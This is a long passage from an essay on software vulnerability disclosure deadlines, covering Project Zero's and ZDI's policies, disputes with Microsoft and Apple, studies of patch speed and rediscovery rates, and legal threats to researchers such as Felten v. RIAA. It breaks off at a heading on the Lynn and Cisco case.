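Finders had been threatening to publish since at least the days of 8lgm, but when they make the threat case by case, a vendor can easily persuade them to delay. Suppose the researcher who found the Larder flaw warns the vendor that she will publish if it takes too long. In late May, after she has waited twelve weeks, the vendor asks for six more. She agrees because she doesn't want to expose Larder's customers, which the vendor knows, and in July it asks again. On any given day, waiting a little longer looks better than publishing, so the wait can go on for years.

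Naming a publication date in the first email helps only if the vendor believes the finder will keep to it, and someone reporting a single flaw will struggle to convince them. A team that reports hundreds of flaws can convince vendors by repeatedly publishing on the stated day, but each extension it grants encourages others to ask for one. Refusing a reasonable request for more time can therefore harm users in one case and still be sensible over hundreds of cases.

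Willis (2020) said that Project Zero wanted to apply its deadlines "without fear or favour" to show that it meant what it said. Because the same rule applies to everyone, the team doesn't have to judge which excuses are true, and no vendor can complain that a competitor got more time. The drawback is that the rule ignores how hard a particular flaw is to fix.

### From six months to seven days

Since 2005, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) has bought flaws from independent researchers and passed them on to vendors. For its first five years, it set no deadline and waited for vendors to release a patch. By August 2010, 31 high-risk flaws had been waiting for a patch for more than a year, and some reports were three years old. In Dark Reading's *Researchers Throw Down Vulnerability-Disclosure Gauntlet* (2010), ZDI's Aaron Portnoy said that vendors allowed as much time as they needed "took more time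 than they needed".

From then on, ZDI gave vendors six months to patch, including for vulnerabilities already in its backlog. When the deadline passed, it would publish a limited advisory telling users how to protect themselves. A vendor could ask for an extension, but ZDI would publish their correspondence once the patch was out, so customers could see why the vendor had wanted more time.

Rapid7 had recently set a limit of 15 days, after which it reported an unpatched flaw to CERT/CC, which had its own 45-day deadline. Rapid7's chief security officer, HD Moore, thought 60 days was long enough to tell whether a vendor would prioritize a fix. Microsoft still refused to set any timetable.

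The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) had cut its own limit to 120 days by early 2015, and its *Disclosure Policy* keeps that figure. A vendor that never answers gets only 15 business days. In August 2022, ZDI added shorter limits for flaws left by a faulty patch. Vendors get 30 days if the flaw is critical and attacks are under way or imminent, 60 if it is serious but the old patch offers some protection, and 90 otherwise. In TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022), Dustin Childs of ZDI explained that ZDI had been buying the same bugs more than once because researchers kept finding ways around the patches.

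ZDI can also tolerate a longer wait than most users can. When it notifies a vendor, it may send its company's customers filters that protect them against the flaw. Other users have to wait for the patch or the advisory.

In May 2013, Google cut its proposed limit for flaws already under attack from 60 days to seven, arguing that more computers would be compromised each day such a flaw stayed secret and unpatched. According to Computerworld, Google would support researchers who published details after a week "without a patch or advisory". A reader commenting on Google's *Disclosure timeline for vulnerabilities under active attack* (2013) objected that companies could never write, test and install a patch for business software in a week. The reader suggested releasing guidance instead, which Google's rule already allowed, since an advisory was enough to meet it.

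### Why 90?

Ben Hawkes, a member of Google's Project Zero, said that its deadline policy dated from the team's formation in early 2014, according to eWeek. Google announced the team that July. For more than a decade before that, Google's researchers had let vendors decide the timing of disclosure. Many fixes took over six months under that arrangement and some never came, according to the team's FAQ (Project Zero, 2019).

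In the most direct explanation of the number, Google (2015) called 90 days a "middle-of-the-road" choice that was "reasonably calibrated for the current state of the industry", citing deadlines of 45 days at CERT/CC, 90 at Yahoo and 120 at ZDI. Project Zero later added that it had tried to make the period ambitious, fair and achievable. Both explanations are about what vendors could manage. But Google's main argument for having a deadline was that attackers often already knew of the flaws its researchers found in popular products. If so, 90 days is a long time to leave users exposed, and Google's explanation does not show that they are safer with 90 days than with 60.

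### Two days in January 2015

On 13 October 2014, Google's Project Zero told Microsoft about a flaw in Windows 8.1 that let an ordinary user gain an administrator's powers. The 90 days ended on Sunday 11 January 2015, two days before Microsoft planned to release the patch in its regular monthly update. Microsoft asked Google to wait until then, but Google published the flaw on the Sunday.

Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's Security Response Center, replied in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". He argued that most customers rely on updates and do nothing when they hear of a flaw, and that fixing an online service differs from fixing a decade-old platform on which thousands of firms have built software. He also claimed that when finders report flaws privately, attackers exploit almost none of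 them before a patch is out, but that attackers exploit flaws published early far more often.

Betz gave no numbers for that comparison, and it isn't fair. Finders are more likely to publish early when attacks have already begun, and a vendor can miss quiet attacks on flaws it is still fixing. Microsoft's own policy let it publish before a patch if there were attacks, the details were already public or the vendor didn't respond. But none of these exceptions obviously applied here, since Microsoft had answered and named a date. Others had little sympathy for Microsoft. Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) accused it of having forced its own self-serving disclosure policy on the industry ten years earlier.

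Later that month, Project Zero published three flaws in OS X, Apple's desktop operating system, along with proof-of-concept code. It had reported them to Apple on 20, 21 and 23 October, and published each one when its deadline passed. An attacker would already have needed some access to the computer to exploit them. An earlier release seemed to have fixed one flaw, and MacRumors' *Apple's OS X 10.10.2 to Fix Security Vulnerabilities* (2015) reported that a test version of the next update fixed the other two. Graham Cluley, an independent researcher quoted in iTnews' *Google outs three Apple zero-day vulnerabilities*, called Google's behaviour schoolboy antics and pointed out that Android had unpatched flaws of its own.

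Microsoft had already scheduled its patch and Apple had written its fixes, so publishing the flaws could no longer do much to hurry either company. The main benefit was to show other vendors that Google would enforce its deadline. In eWeek's *Google Disclosure of Windows 8.1 Flaw Raises Questions*, Hawkes defended the policy, saying it stopped vendors from withholding details indefinitely. That is a good argument for having a deadline, but it doesn't explain why Google could not wait for Microsoft's release on Tuesday.

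In February Google added a 14-day grace period for vendors that said before the deadline that they would release a patch on a specific day within that period. Google also moved deadlines that fell on a weekend or American public holiday to the next working day. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero bug reporting rules softened* linked the changes to the complaints from Microsoft and Apple. Either change would have helped with the Windows flaw, though moving its deadline to Monday would still have put it a day before the patch. More importantly, vendors could now get a short delay without bargaining, under a rule that applied to everyone.

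Project Zero still rarely allowed longer delays. In 2018 Microsoft asked several times for more time to fix a medium-severity flaw in a Windows 10 security feature, and the team refused, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Project Zero to Microsoft*. Project Zero's published list shows ten exceptions among 2,103 cases. They include Spectre and Meltdown, a family of processor flaws that stayed private for 216 days, and four flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems that attackers could exploit over the internet.

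### Changing when the details come out

Until 2020, Project Zero published a flaw after 90 days or once the vendor had fixed it, whichever came first. If a vendor released a patch on day 20, Project Zero could publish the details soon afterwards, while most of the vendor's customers were still vulnerable. Vendors complained that they couldn't predict when a researcher would decide that a flaw was fixed. Willis also worried that pressure for speed encouraged "papering over the cracks", which could let attackers make a small change to an old exploit and use it again.

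In its 2020 trial, Project Zero addressed all this by publishing on day 90 regardless of when the patch came out. A vendor that patched early would give its users more time to update and could use any remaining time to look for similar flaws. If the patch was incomplete, Project Zero would add the new details to the existing report, which might already be public, without starting another 90 days. Other teams adopted similar rules, including Facebook's that September, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*.

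The incentive didn't work as intended. Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in how quickly vendors produced patches, and vendors still worried that details came out before most users had updated. If a vendor patched on day 85, its users had only five days to update before publication. Since 2021, Project Zero has therefore given vendors 90 days to release a patch, and users 30 days from its release to install it before the team publishes the details. In the example in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a patch released on day 47 means publication on day 77.

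| Vendor releases the patch on | Details public, before 2020 | Details public, 2020 | Details public, since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | From day 20 | Day 90 | Day 50 |
| Day 47 | From day 47 | Day 90 | Day 77 |
| Day 83 | From day 83 | Day 90 | Day 113 |
| Day 100, with a grace period | Some time after the patch | Day 100 | Day 120 |
| No patch within 104 days | From day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |

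Willis said the 2021 rule gave vendors more time, but it does so only for those that patch after day 60. A vendor that patches on day 20 gets 30 days for its users to update, down from 70 under the 2020 rule. For flaws under attack, the vendor has seven days to release a patch, with a possible three-day grace period, and the details also come out 30 days after the patch.

Willis conceded that the extra month would make it harder for defenders to judge their risk, test patches and write rules for detecting attacks. He presented the 90- and 30-day periods as a starting point that Project Zero would gradually shorten, probably to 84 and 28 days in 2022. Both numbers are divisible by seven, so a deadline would rarely fall on a weekend. It did not do so, and was still using 90 and 30 days in July 2025. The reports it filed on 30 October 2026 still had 90-day deadlines.

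### Patches that stop halfway

Even when a vendor meets the deadline, users may have nothing to install. In June and July 2022 Project Zero reported five flaws in the driver for Mali, a graphics processor that Arm designs and many phone makers use. One could corrupt the memory of the phone's core software, and three others could let a malicious app take full control of the phone. Arm fixed the flaws in July and August, and Project Zero waited its 30 days and published the details by mid-September. Project Zero then tested its own phones, and Beer (2022) reported in November that every test device with a Mali processor was still vulnerable. The affected phones included Google's own Pixel and models from Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo.

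By Project Zero's rules this was a success, since Arm had patched promptly. But the 30 days had started when Arm released code that no phone owner could use. Project Zero uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the time between an upstream vendor, here Arm, releasing a fix and downstream vendors including it in their products. Beer wrote that closing this gap quickly is arguably more important than users updating quickly, because users can't update until the phone maker releases the fix. The delay was also dangerous, as several sources had told the team that attackers could already buy exploits for the same flaws.

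Project Zero began a trial of Reporting Transparency on 29 July 2025 to try to shorten the upstream gap. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team announces which vendor received the report, which product it concerns, when it was filed and when the 90 days expire. A phone maker can then see that a fix is coming and ask about it. Willis acknowledged that the announcements could bring unwelcome attention to vendors with nobody downstream, but said these were now a minority of the vendors Project Zero reported to.

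He also said the announcements would not help attackers, because they contain no technical details. That is plausible for a single report, since everyone assumes that a complicated program has flaws somewhere, but it is less clear for a group of reports. On 30 October 2026 the team filed eight reports about Apple's image-handling code, and anyone reading the list could guess that this code was worth searching for flaws.

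So far the trial has measured the gap poorly. Project Zero's table lists the first date on which the team knew a user's device was protected, but that entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports in the 2026 table. In one 2025 case with a known date, a Samsung fix dated 7 October reached a Galaxy S24 Ultra three weeks later.

### How often vendors meet the deadline

Willis claimed in January 2020 that vendors were fixing 97.7% of reported flaws within the deadline, whereas in 2014 some fixes had taken more than six months. The team's figure for its whole history to July 2025 is 95.5%. Its figure since the grace period began is 96.9%, but this counts patches released during the extra two weeks as on time. Without them, the figure is about 85%.

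Schoen (2022) broke down the flaws that Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021 and vendors fixed:

| Vendor | Flaws fixed | Within 90 days | In grace period | Later | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 73 | 7 | 4 | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 61 | 15 | 4 | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 53 | 2 | 1 | 44 |
| Linux | 25 | 24 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Adobe | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 65 |
| Mozilla | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 46 |
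| Samsung | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 72 |
| Oracle | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 109 |
| All, including others | 346 | 294 | 34 | 18 | 61 |

The average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days for those reported in 2019 to 52 for those reported in 2021. Schoen suspected that Microsoft's times were long because of its monthly patch schedule. Browser fixes also had to wait for a release. For WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, developers took about 12 days to put a fix in the public source code and another 61 to ship it to users. Attackers could read the fix during those two months. Chrome took about 5 days to publish a fix and another 25 to ship it.

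Project Zero compiled all of these figures about its own work, and Schoen noted their limits. The numbers are small, and its researchers choose their own targets, so an average can fall because they moved on to vendors that patch faster. He also thought that vendors might handle Project Zero's reports unusually quickly because they know it will publish. The team's FAQ says that some vendors have dealt with its reports at the expense of others that came without a deadline, so some of the improvement may come from vendors moving its reports ahead of others.

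The recent tables look worse than the averages. Of the 46 reports in the 2026 table whose 90 days had run out by 3 November, vendors had closed 37 within the deadline and three more in the grace period. The other six were still open. One of these, for Samsung, was only two days late, but the other five were all for Google's own Android software or Pixel phones, and Google had known about two of them since 17 March. Among the reports from 2025, three flaws in a Google component called BigWave took about 200 days to fix and one of Meta's took 148. Microsoft delivered all twelve of its fixes within 104 days, but seven came between day 92 and day 103, so it now regularly uses the grace period.

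Project Zero's tables list Google's late patches alongside everyone else's, so they don't support Cluley's 2015 suggestion that Google was harder on its competitors than on itself. They also show that Pixel owners did not get a patch within seven months, despite a public deadline set by Google's own researchers.

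## Does publishing flaws speed up patches, and does it cause attacks?

Project Zero's tables show how quickly vendors patch when they face a deadline, but not how quickly the same vendors would have patched without one. Finding that out requires comparing flaws that became public with flaws that only the vendor knew about, which a few economists and computer scientists did in the 2000s. Others counted attacks before and after publication. Their work suggests that publication speeds up patches and also leads to attacks, though nearly all of it relies on records that other people kept for other purposes.

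### How much faster vendors patch

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. In the version published in 2010, they reported that disclosure raises the chance that a vendor releases the patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

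To see how these figures could fit together, suppose a vendor has the same chance of releasing a patch every day and takes 50 days on average when nobody else knows about the flaw. If publication multiplies the daily chance by 2.37, the average falls by 29 days, to 21. Real vendors don't have a constant daily chance, because they have to write and test the patch before they can release it.

Arora and colleagues also found that open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, and that vendors fixed severe flaws sooner. Vendors also patched faster when CERT/CC handled the flaw, though this may be because CERT/CC took on the flaws that vendors cared about most.

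Finders chose which flaws to publish, so published and unpublished flaws may have differed from the start. If finders tended to publish when attackers were already using a flaw, the vendor would have hurried anyway, and the estimated effect of publication on patching speed is too high. If they published mainly when a vendor was stubborn, the estimate is too low. A 2016 post on The Shape of Code, a software-engineering blog, plots the study's data as the share of flaws still unpatched at each age, and its author questions the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. The plot cannot separate the effect of publicity from that of severity or the type of vendor. According to the post, the data are from 2001–2003, so the size of the effect may be different now.

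Faster patches may also be worse. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. That doesn't show that haste was to blame, but Arora and colleagues estimated only how soon patches came out, not how well they worked.

*Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) examines the effects of disclosure on both vendors and attackers. According to Ozment's summary in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, it found that immediate publication made vendors faster and more likely to patch at all, but also increased attacks, possibly from zero, so users as a whole may have ended up worse off.

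### When attacks rise

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) examines the three flaws with the most incidents reported to CERT/CC between 1996 and 1999. It counts an incident only if its summary clearly describes a successful break-in through that flaw.

| Flaw | Details public | First known attack script | Reported break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| phf, a phone-book program shipped with web servers | 5 February 1996 | June 1996 | Rose sharply in August 1996 and lasted until November 1998 |
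| IMAP, a mail server (first of two flaws) | 2 March 1997 | 1 May 1997 | Lasted a year or more |
| BIND, which translates internet names into addresses | 8 April 1998 | Almost two months later | Lasted about six months |

In the three cases Arbaugh and colleagues studied, few break-ins happened while attackers had only a description of the flaw. Break-ins increased after someone wrote a script that people with little skill could run. The researchers concluded that automating an attack, and not just disclosing the flaw, set off widespread intrusions. In all three cases a patch had been available for at least a month before sites reported break-ins, so sites that installed it promptly would have been safe. The researchers were surprised by how badly administrators maintained their machines.

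This partly supports CERT/CC's policy of publishing a description but no exploit. Somebody still has to learn of a flaw before writing a script for it, and in these cases the script followed within four months. Arbaugh and colleagues allowed that disclosure might be a "second-order" cause for that reason. They also chose the three most-attacked flaws and left out published flaws that nobody attacked, so their figures can't show how often publication leads to attacks. Most sites didn't report break-ins, and those that did may have stopped once a flaw was no longer new.

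Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues (2000), in *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations*, found that the total number of reports for each of the three flaws followed the same kind of formula, a constant plus a multiple of the square root of the time since attacks began. If you ignore the constant, half of the reports from the first four years arrive in the first year. This fits the phf case, where reports were still coming in more than two years after the fix.

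Later research supports the idea that the timing of exploit code matters, though it doesn't always favour attackers. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis covering 15 months. In about nine of them, attackers exploited vulnerabilities at a higher rate than defenders patched them, and in the other six defenders were ahead. Each side had periods of advantage whether the exploit or the patch came first, partly because some companies can't or don't install a patch before attackers move.

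Attackers also exploit some flaws long before anyone publishes them. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which attacks on zero-days had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Publication did not cause the first attacks on these flaws, though it may have attracted many more.

### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

In January 2004 Eric Rescorla, a security consultant, announced a paper to Bugtraq's readers (Rescorla (2004), in *Paper announcement*). It questioned whether people should spend their time finding flaws, as many of those readers did. A journal published the paper the following year.

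In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla imagines a researcher who is the first person to discover a flaw. She can say nothing, or she can report it, and the vendor then releases a patch and a notice together. He calls the cost of the attacks that follow publication Cpub. If an attacker finds the flaw first, a few people use it secretly for a period, which adds a further cost, Cpriv.

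| | Nobody else finds the flaw | An attacker finds it |
|---|---|---|
| She reports it | Cpub | Cpub |
| She says nothing | 0 | Cpub + Cpriv |

If p is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, Cpriv the damage from secret attacks and Cpub the damage from public ones, reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only when p × (Cpriv + Cpub) is greater than Cpub. If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p has to be above 80%. The argument counts against coordinated disclosure as much as against full disclosure, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch and many users are slow to install it.

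To estimate how likely two people are to find the same flaw, Rescorla asked whether finding flaws leaves noticeably fewer to find. Two people are quite likely to find the same one if a program has few flaws and researchers are working through them, but probably won't if it has a vast number. In that case, finding flaws would also do little to make the program safer, because attackers would have plenty left.

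Eric Rescorla used ICAT, a public database of vulnerabilities, to check whether people found fewer flaws in a product as it aged. He saw no significant decline in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 with 111 flaws and Solaris 2.5.1 with 106. He then grouped flaws by the year in which programmers had introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear fall. When he pooled 1,391 flaws, which he knew would exaggerate any decline, he got a half-life of about 2.5 years, the time it would take to find half of the flaws in a product. The rate of discovery did not fall any faster for severe flaws than for the rest.

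Rescorla argued that reporting flaws might not be worthwhile even if attackers would eventually find them all, because people prefer a later cost to the same cost now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting reduces the total cost only if discovery by an attacker is at least 12% worse than discovery by a researcher. At a rate of 12%, it has to be at least 52% worse. He doubted that it was, since administrators would notice heavy use of a secret flaw, and some observers put the average time from discovery to disclosure at about a month. The figure of 312 days weakens his argument, although long secret attacks may have few victims.

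Rescorla wrote that the ICAT vulnerability database was in "quite bad shape" and that he couldn't measure how hard people had looked for flaws in each program. He concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort spent finding flaws, not that finding them was definitely harmful. He suggested moving some of that effort into faster patching, which would reduce the damage from attacks after disclosure (Cpub) and make disclosure more worthwhile. He left out any pressure that disclosure puts on vendors to write safer software, because he knew of no good data on it. The obvious example of such pressure is Microsoft's 2002 halt in Windows development to work on security, but that is a single case with several possible causes.

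### The reply from OpenBSD

The first objections were to Rescorla's value for p, the probability that someone else would rediscover a bug. Christopher Cramer (2004) complained on Bugtraq that Rescorla had assumed rediscovery was very unlikely only because programs have many bugs and people have found few of them. In June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon said that, in his experience, the bugs he found were the ones other people were likely to find. In his reply, also titled *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) agreed that rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

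Ozment, then at Cambridge, took up both questions in 2005. He chose OpenBSD, a free operating system, partly because its developers search so hard for flaws that any decline ought to show there. OpenBSD also publishes every change to its source code, so he could trace each flaw back to the day someone wrote it, which ICAT didn't allow. He counted 39 flaws that were in version 2.2 at its release in December 1997 and were discovered over the next 30 months.

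Ozment then tried ten statistical models that engineers use to predict how many faults remain in a product. Two fitted well, and both implied that the flaws were running out. One estimated that about 11 remained, and the other about 4, with a range up to 18. Even if 18 remained, people would have found two-thirds of the flaws in two and a half years. But 39 flaws is a small sample, and Ozment accepted Rescorla's point that models that assume no decline might fit it too.

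In 2006 Ozment and Stuart Schechter repeated the analysis with more data in *Milk or Wine*. They still found that people were reporting fewer flaws in OpenBSD's old code over time, but the decline began later and was slower than Ozment had predicted. The median lifetime of the old flaws was at least 2.6 years, almost the same as the half-life that Rescorla had offered as his best case. The two sides therefore disagreed much less about the speed of the decline than about what to conclude from it. OpenBSD is also an unusually favourable case, since most of its code stayed the same for years and careful people kept reading it. A vendor that adds a lot of new code with every release could remove old flaws at the same rate and still have plenty left, because the new code would add more.

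### How likely someone else is to find the flaw

The value of an embargo depends largely on whether, and how soon, someone else would find the flaw. If nobody else would ever find the Larder flaw, keeping it private for a year would not harm Larder's customers. If a thief will find it next week, an embargo only keeps the customers from protecting themselves.

Ozment searched Microsoft's security bulletins for flaws that more than one person had found independently. The bulletins sometimes thank several people for reporting the same flaw, and he confirmed with the finders, or from their published reports, that they had worked separately. From 2002 to 2004, Microsoft credited someone outside the company for 182 flaws, and at least two people had independently reported 14 of them (7.7%) before Microsoft released the patch. Three people separately reported one flaw between 6 May and 7 July 2004.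 One person reported another flaw in about April 2002, and a second person reported it in August 2004, while Microsoft was still working on the patch.

The true figure could be higher, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone and an attacker who found the same flaw would not have reported it. It could also be lower if Microsoft sometimes merged two similar flaws into one. Ozment suggested that people find the same flaws because they use the same tools, search the same small part of a program that handles security, and all go looking when someone describes a new kind of mistake. Between August and October 2004, people published 22 flaws in software that handles image files.

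Two studies from 2017 give very different rates at which separate people find the same flaw. RAND, an American research institute, estimated that other people find about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, a figure that Lbath and colleagues still cite. Its researchers studied roughly 200 exploits that a private group had kept and checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked at more than 4,300 flaws, many of them in web browsers, for cases in which separate people had reported the same one, and estimated a rate of 15% to 20% within a year.

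The two groups studied different kinds of flaws. People who stockpile exploits want flaws that will last, so they tend to keep the ones that others would struggle to find. Herr and his colleagues counted flaws in popular products that many people were searching at once, often with similar tools and for a cash reward. RAND's method also misses anyone who found the same flaw and kept quiet, whereas a vendor's records will show two reports even if neither finder published. For a flaw that a researcher has just reported in a popular browser, the higher estimate is probably the better guide. Neither estimate fits the Larder flaw well, because almost anyone who tried the export page would find it.

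An annual rate gives the chance of rediscovery during an embargo of any length, provided the chance is the same every day. Call the rate λ and the length of the embargo T. Divide T into n short periods. The chance that someone finds the flaw in any one of them is about λT/n, so the chance that nobody does is 1 − λT/n. The chance that nobody finds it in any of the n periods is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which gets closer to e^(−λT) as the periods get shorter. The chance that somebody does find it is therefore:

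1 − e^(−λT)

Rescorla used the same formula. If 5.7% of flaws are rediscovered in a year, then 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.057, so the rediscovery rate λ is about 0.0587 per year. Ninety days is 0.247 of a year, so λT is 0.0145 and the chance of rediscovery in that time is about 1.4%.

| Basis for the rate | In a year | In 45 days | In 90 days | In 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 5.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
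| Herr, Schneier and Morris, lower figure | 15% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris, upper figure | 20% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| Ozment, if Microsoft took 90 days per patch | 28% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.8% |

The last row is a rough estimate because Microsoft took anywhere from six weeks to two years to fix each of the 14 flaws. Even low rates matter for a team that reports many flaws. If all of Project Zero's 2,103 cases had stayed private for 90 days, someone else would have found about 30 of them in that time at RAND's rate, and more than 110 at the upper rate from Herr and his colleagues.

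It is doubtful that the daily chance of rediscovery is constant. In the Android flaws that Herr and his colleagues studied, 13.9% had a second finder within 60 days and 20% within 90, but only a little over 21% within 120. This is the expected pattern if several people start looking in the same place at the same time. For such flaws, the formula underestimates rediscoveries in the first few weeks, and a shorter embargo would avoid fewer rediscoveries than the table implies.

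The formula also covers only the time after the researcher's own discovery. If the flaw had already been in the product for five years, with a 5.7% chance each year that someone else would find it, the chance that somebody had already found it would be about 25%. Some of those people would have reported it and the vendor would have fixed it, but nobody knows how many would have kept it to themselves. Rescorla advised researchers to assume they were the first to find a flaw unless they had evidence otherwise, which seems too confident for an old flaw in a popular product.

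### Choosing the best deadline

Economists have modelled the disclosure deadline as a trade-off. A longer wait gives the vendor time to produce a better patch, but leaves users exposed to anyone who finds the flaw in the meantime. In a model by Arora, Telang and Xu, which Ozment summarises, a faster patch costs the vendor more, and the chance that an attacker has found the flaw rises with time. Without the threat of publication, the vendor in the model takes too long, so the best policy is to threaten publication sooner than the vendor would like, rather than to publish immediately or never. This still holds if some users never install the patch. Ozment objected that the model did not properly weigh the harm of publishing early against the risk of rediscovery.

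Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2005), which Ozment also summarizes, found that the best deadline depends on how hard the patch is to make, how dangerous the flaw is and who uses the product. Google's 2010 proposal, which allowed more time for design errors than for simple memory bugs, was closer to this than Project Zero's fixed 90 days. Cavusoglu and colleagues also found that when a flaw affects several vendors, no policy can guarantee that all of them will release a patch.

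Neither model gives a number of days without an estimate of rediscovery, but the rates above allow a rough calculation. If everyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker who starts using it that day, then at RAND's rate a 90-day embargo exposes users to an average of 0.65 days of secret attacks per flaw, and a 120-day embargo to 1.15 days. This exposure grows roughly with the square of the embargo's length, because a longer embargo makes rediscovery more likely and gives the attacker more time to use the flaw.

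If a vendor has no patch on day 90 and asks for 30 more days, agreeing exposes users to half a day of secret attacks on average, while refusing could expose them to 30 days of open attacks. If a day of secret attacks does as much damage as a day of open attacks, agreeing is better as long as the extra month has at least a one-in-sixty chance of producing the patch. At the rate implied by Ozment's Microsoft figures, the chance has to be at least about 9%, which most vendors who ask for time could probably meet. Agreeing looks worse if attackers already have the flaw, or if users could protect themselves once they knew about it.

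For most individual flaws, rediscovery is too rare to justify refusing a short extension. The case for a strict deadline rests instead on its effect on other vendors. Arora and colleagues' 29-day estimate is the best evidence that vendors respond to publicity at all. But they measured the effect of flaws becoming public, not of a threat to publish them, and no experiment has compared vendors given a firm date with vendors given a flexible one.

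## What legal risks do researchers who disclose flaws face?

A researcher deciding when to publish a flaw must also consider whether the vendor will sue. In the three best-known American cases, no court made a final ruling that the researchers had broken the law, and the technical details became public each time. But legal threats stopped two of the talks from going ahead as planned, and the speaker in the third case gave up his job to speak.

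### What the laws forbid

The main American computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It also forbids transmitting a program, code or command to damage a computer, and some victims can sue under it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also bans unauthorised access, and good intentions are no defence. The legal risk to the finder of the Larder flaw depends largely on whose server she tested. If she installed Larder at home and requested the export page there, she didn't break into anyone's computer. If she used a customer's server to confirm the flaw, she downloaded a stranger's archive, whatever her motive. Looking for flaws in online services is therefore riskier than looking for them in software that anyone can run at home.

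Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, or distributing tools for doing so. Congress was mainly thinking of people who copy films and music. But software is a copyrighted work too, so a researcher who breaks the encryption on a car's software to look for flaws may violate the law even without making copies for others. Violations are crimes only if they are wilful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

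A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The law forbids acquiring a trade secret by improper means, such as theft or bribery, or publishing one acquired that way. In California, reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) is not improper by itself.

Many software licences prohibit reverse engineering, and employers and bug-bounty programmes often require secrecy. Breaking these terms normally leads to a claim for damages, not prosecution. Vendors have therefore argued that a breach also makes the finder's access unauthorised or methods improper, which would make stricter computer-misuse or trade-secret laws apply.

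### Felten and the music industry, 2001

In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to defeat six technologies for protecting digital music. Four were watermarks, signals hidden in a recording so that a player can recognise protected music. A team led by Edward Felten of Princeton took part. *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, Wu and colleagues, 2001) reports that the team had no documentation and no direct access to the software that inserted or detected the marks. The team planned to present its results at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001.

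Verance, whose watermark was already in commercial use, first asked Felten to leave out details such as frequencies. Three days later, Matthew Oppenheim, SDMI's secretary and a senior lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), sent Felten a letter. In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, Oppenheim (2001) argued that the agreement the team had clicked through allowed them to attack the samples but not to publish what they learned. He wrote that publication could therefore expose them to action under the DMCA, and that parts of the watermark were trade secrets. He sent copies to Princeton's general counsel, the workshop's programme chair and the Navy captain who commanded the laboratory where the chair worked.

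On 26 April Felten announced that the team was withdrawing the paper. Oppenheim said the same day that SDMI had never intended to sue, according to Salon (2001). The withdrawal kept little secret because, as Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reported, someone had leaked the letter and one website carried the whole paper.

In June the researchers sued with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asking a court to declare that they had a right to publish. They presented the paper at a USENIX conference in August, after the industry promised not to sue over it, and Felten told IT World Canada that this was only a partial victory. In November Judge Garrett Brown dismissed the case because federal courts can only decide actual disputes, and the defendants now said they had no objection to the papers. The U.S. District Court for the District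 of New Jersey's *Final Hearing Transcript, Felten v. RIAA* (2001) records the researchers' lawyer objecting that the threat had gone beyond one letter. Princeton's counsel had been negotiating daily, and Rice University, where some of the team worked, had hired outside lawyers. The judge called the researchers' fears subjective.

The lawyer also pointed to Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer whom the government had arrested that summer over a program that removed restrictions from electronic books. Brown saw a clear difference, because Sklyarov's employer had offered the program for sale to the public. This distinction gives academics some reassurance, but it gives less to a consultant who sells security tools.

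The government had said in its court filings that the DMCA did not apply to scientists studying access controls. Felten's team accepted this and did not appeal, though Felten said in EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) that they would have preferred an enforceable ruling. The case showed that a company could threaten a researcher until the conference was over, then withdraw the threat and leave the law still unclear.

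### Lynn and Cisco, 2005

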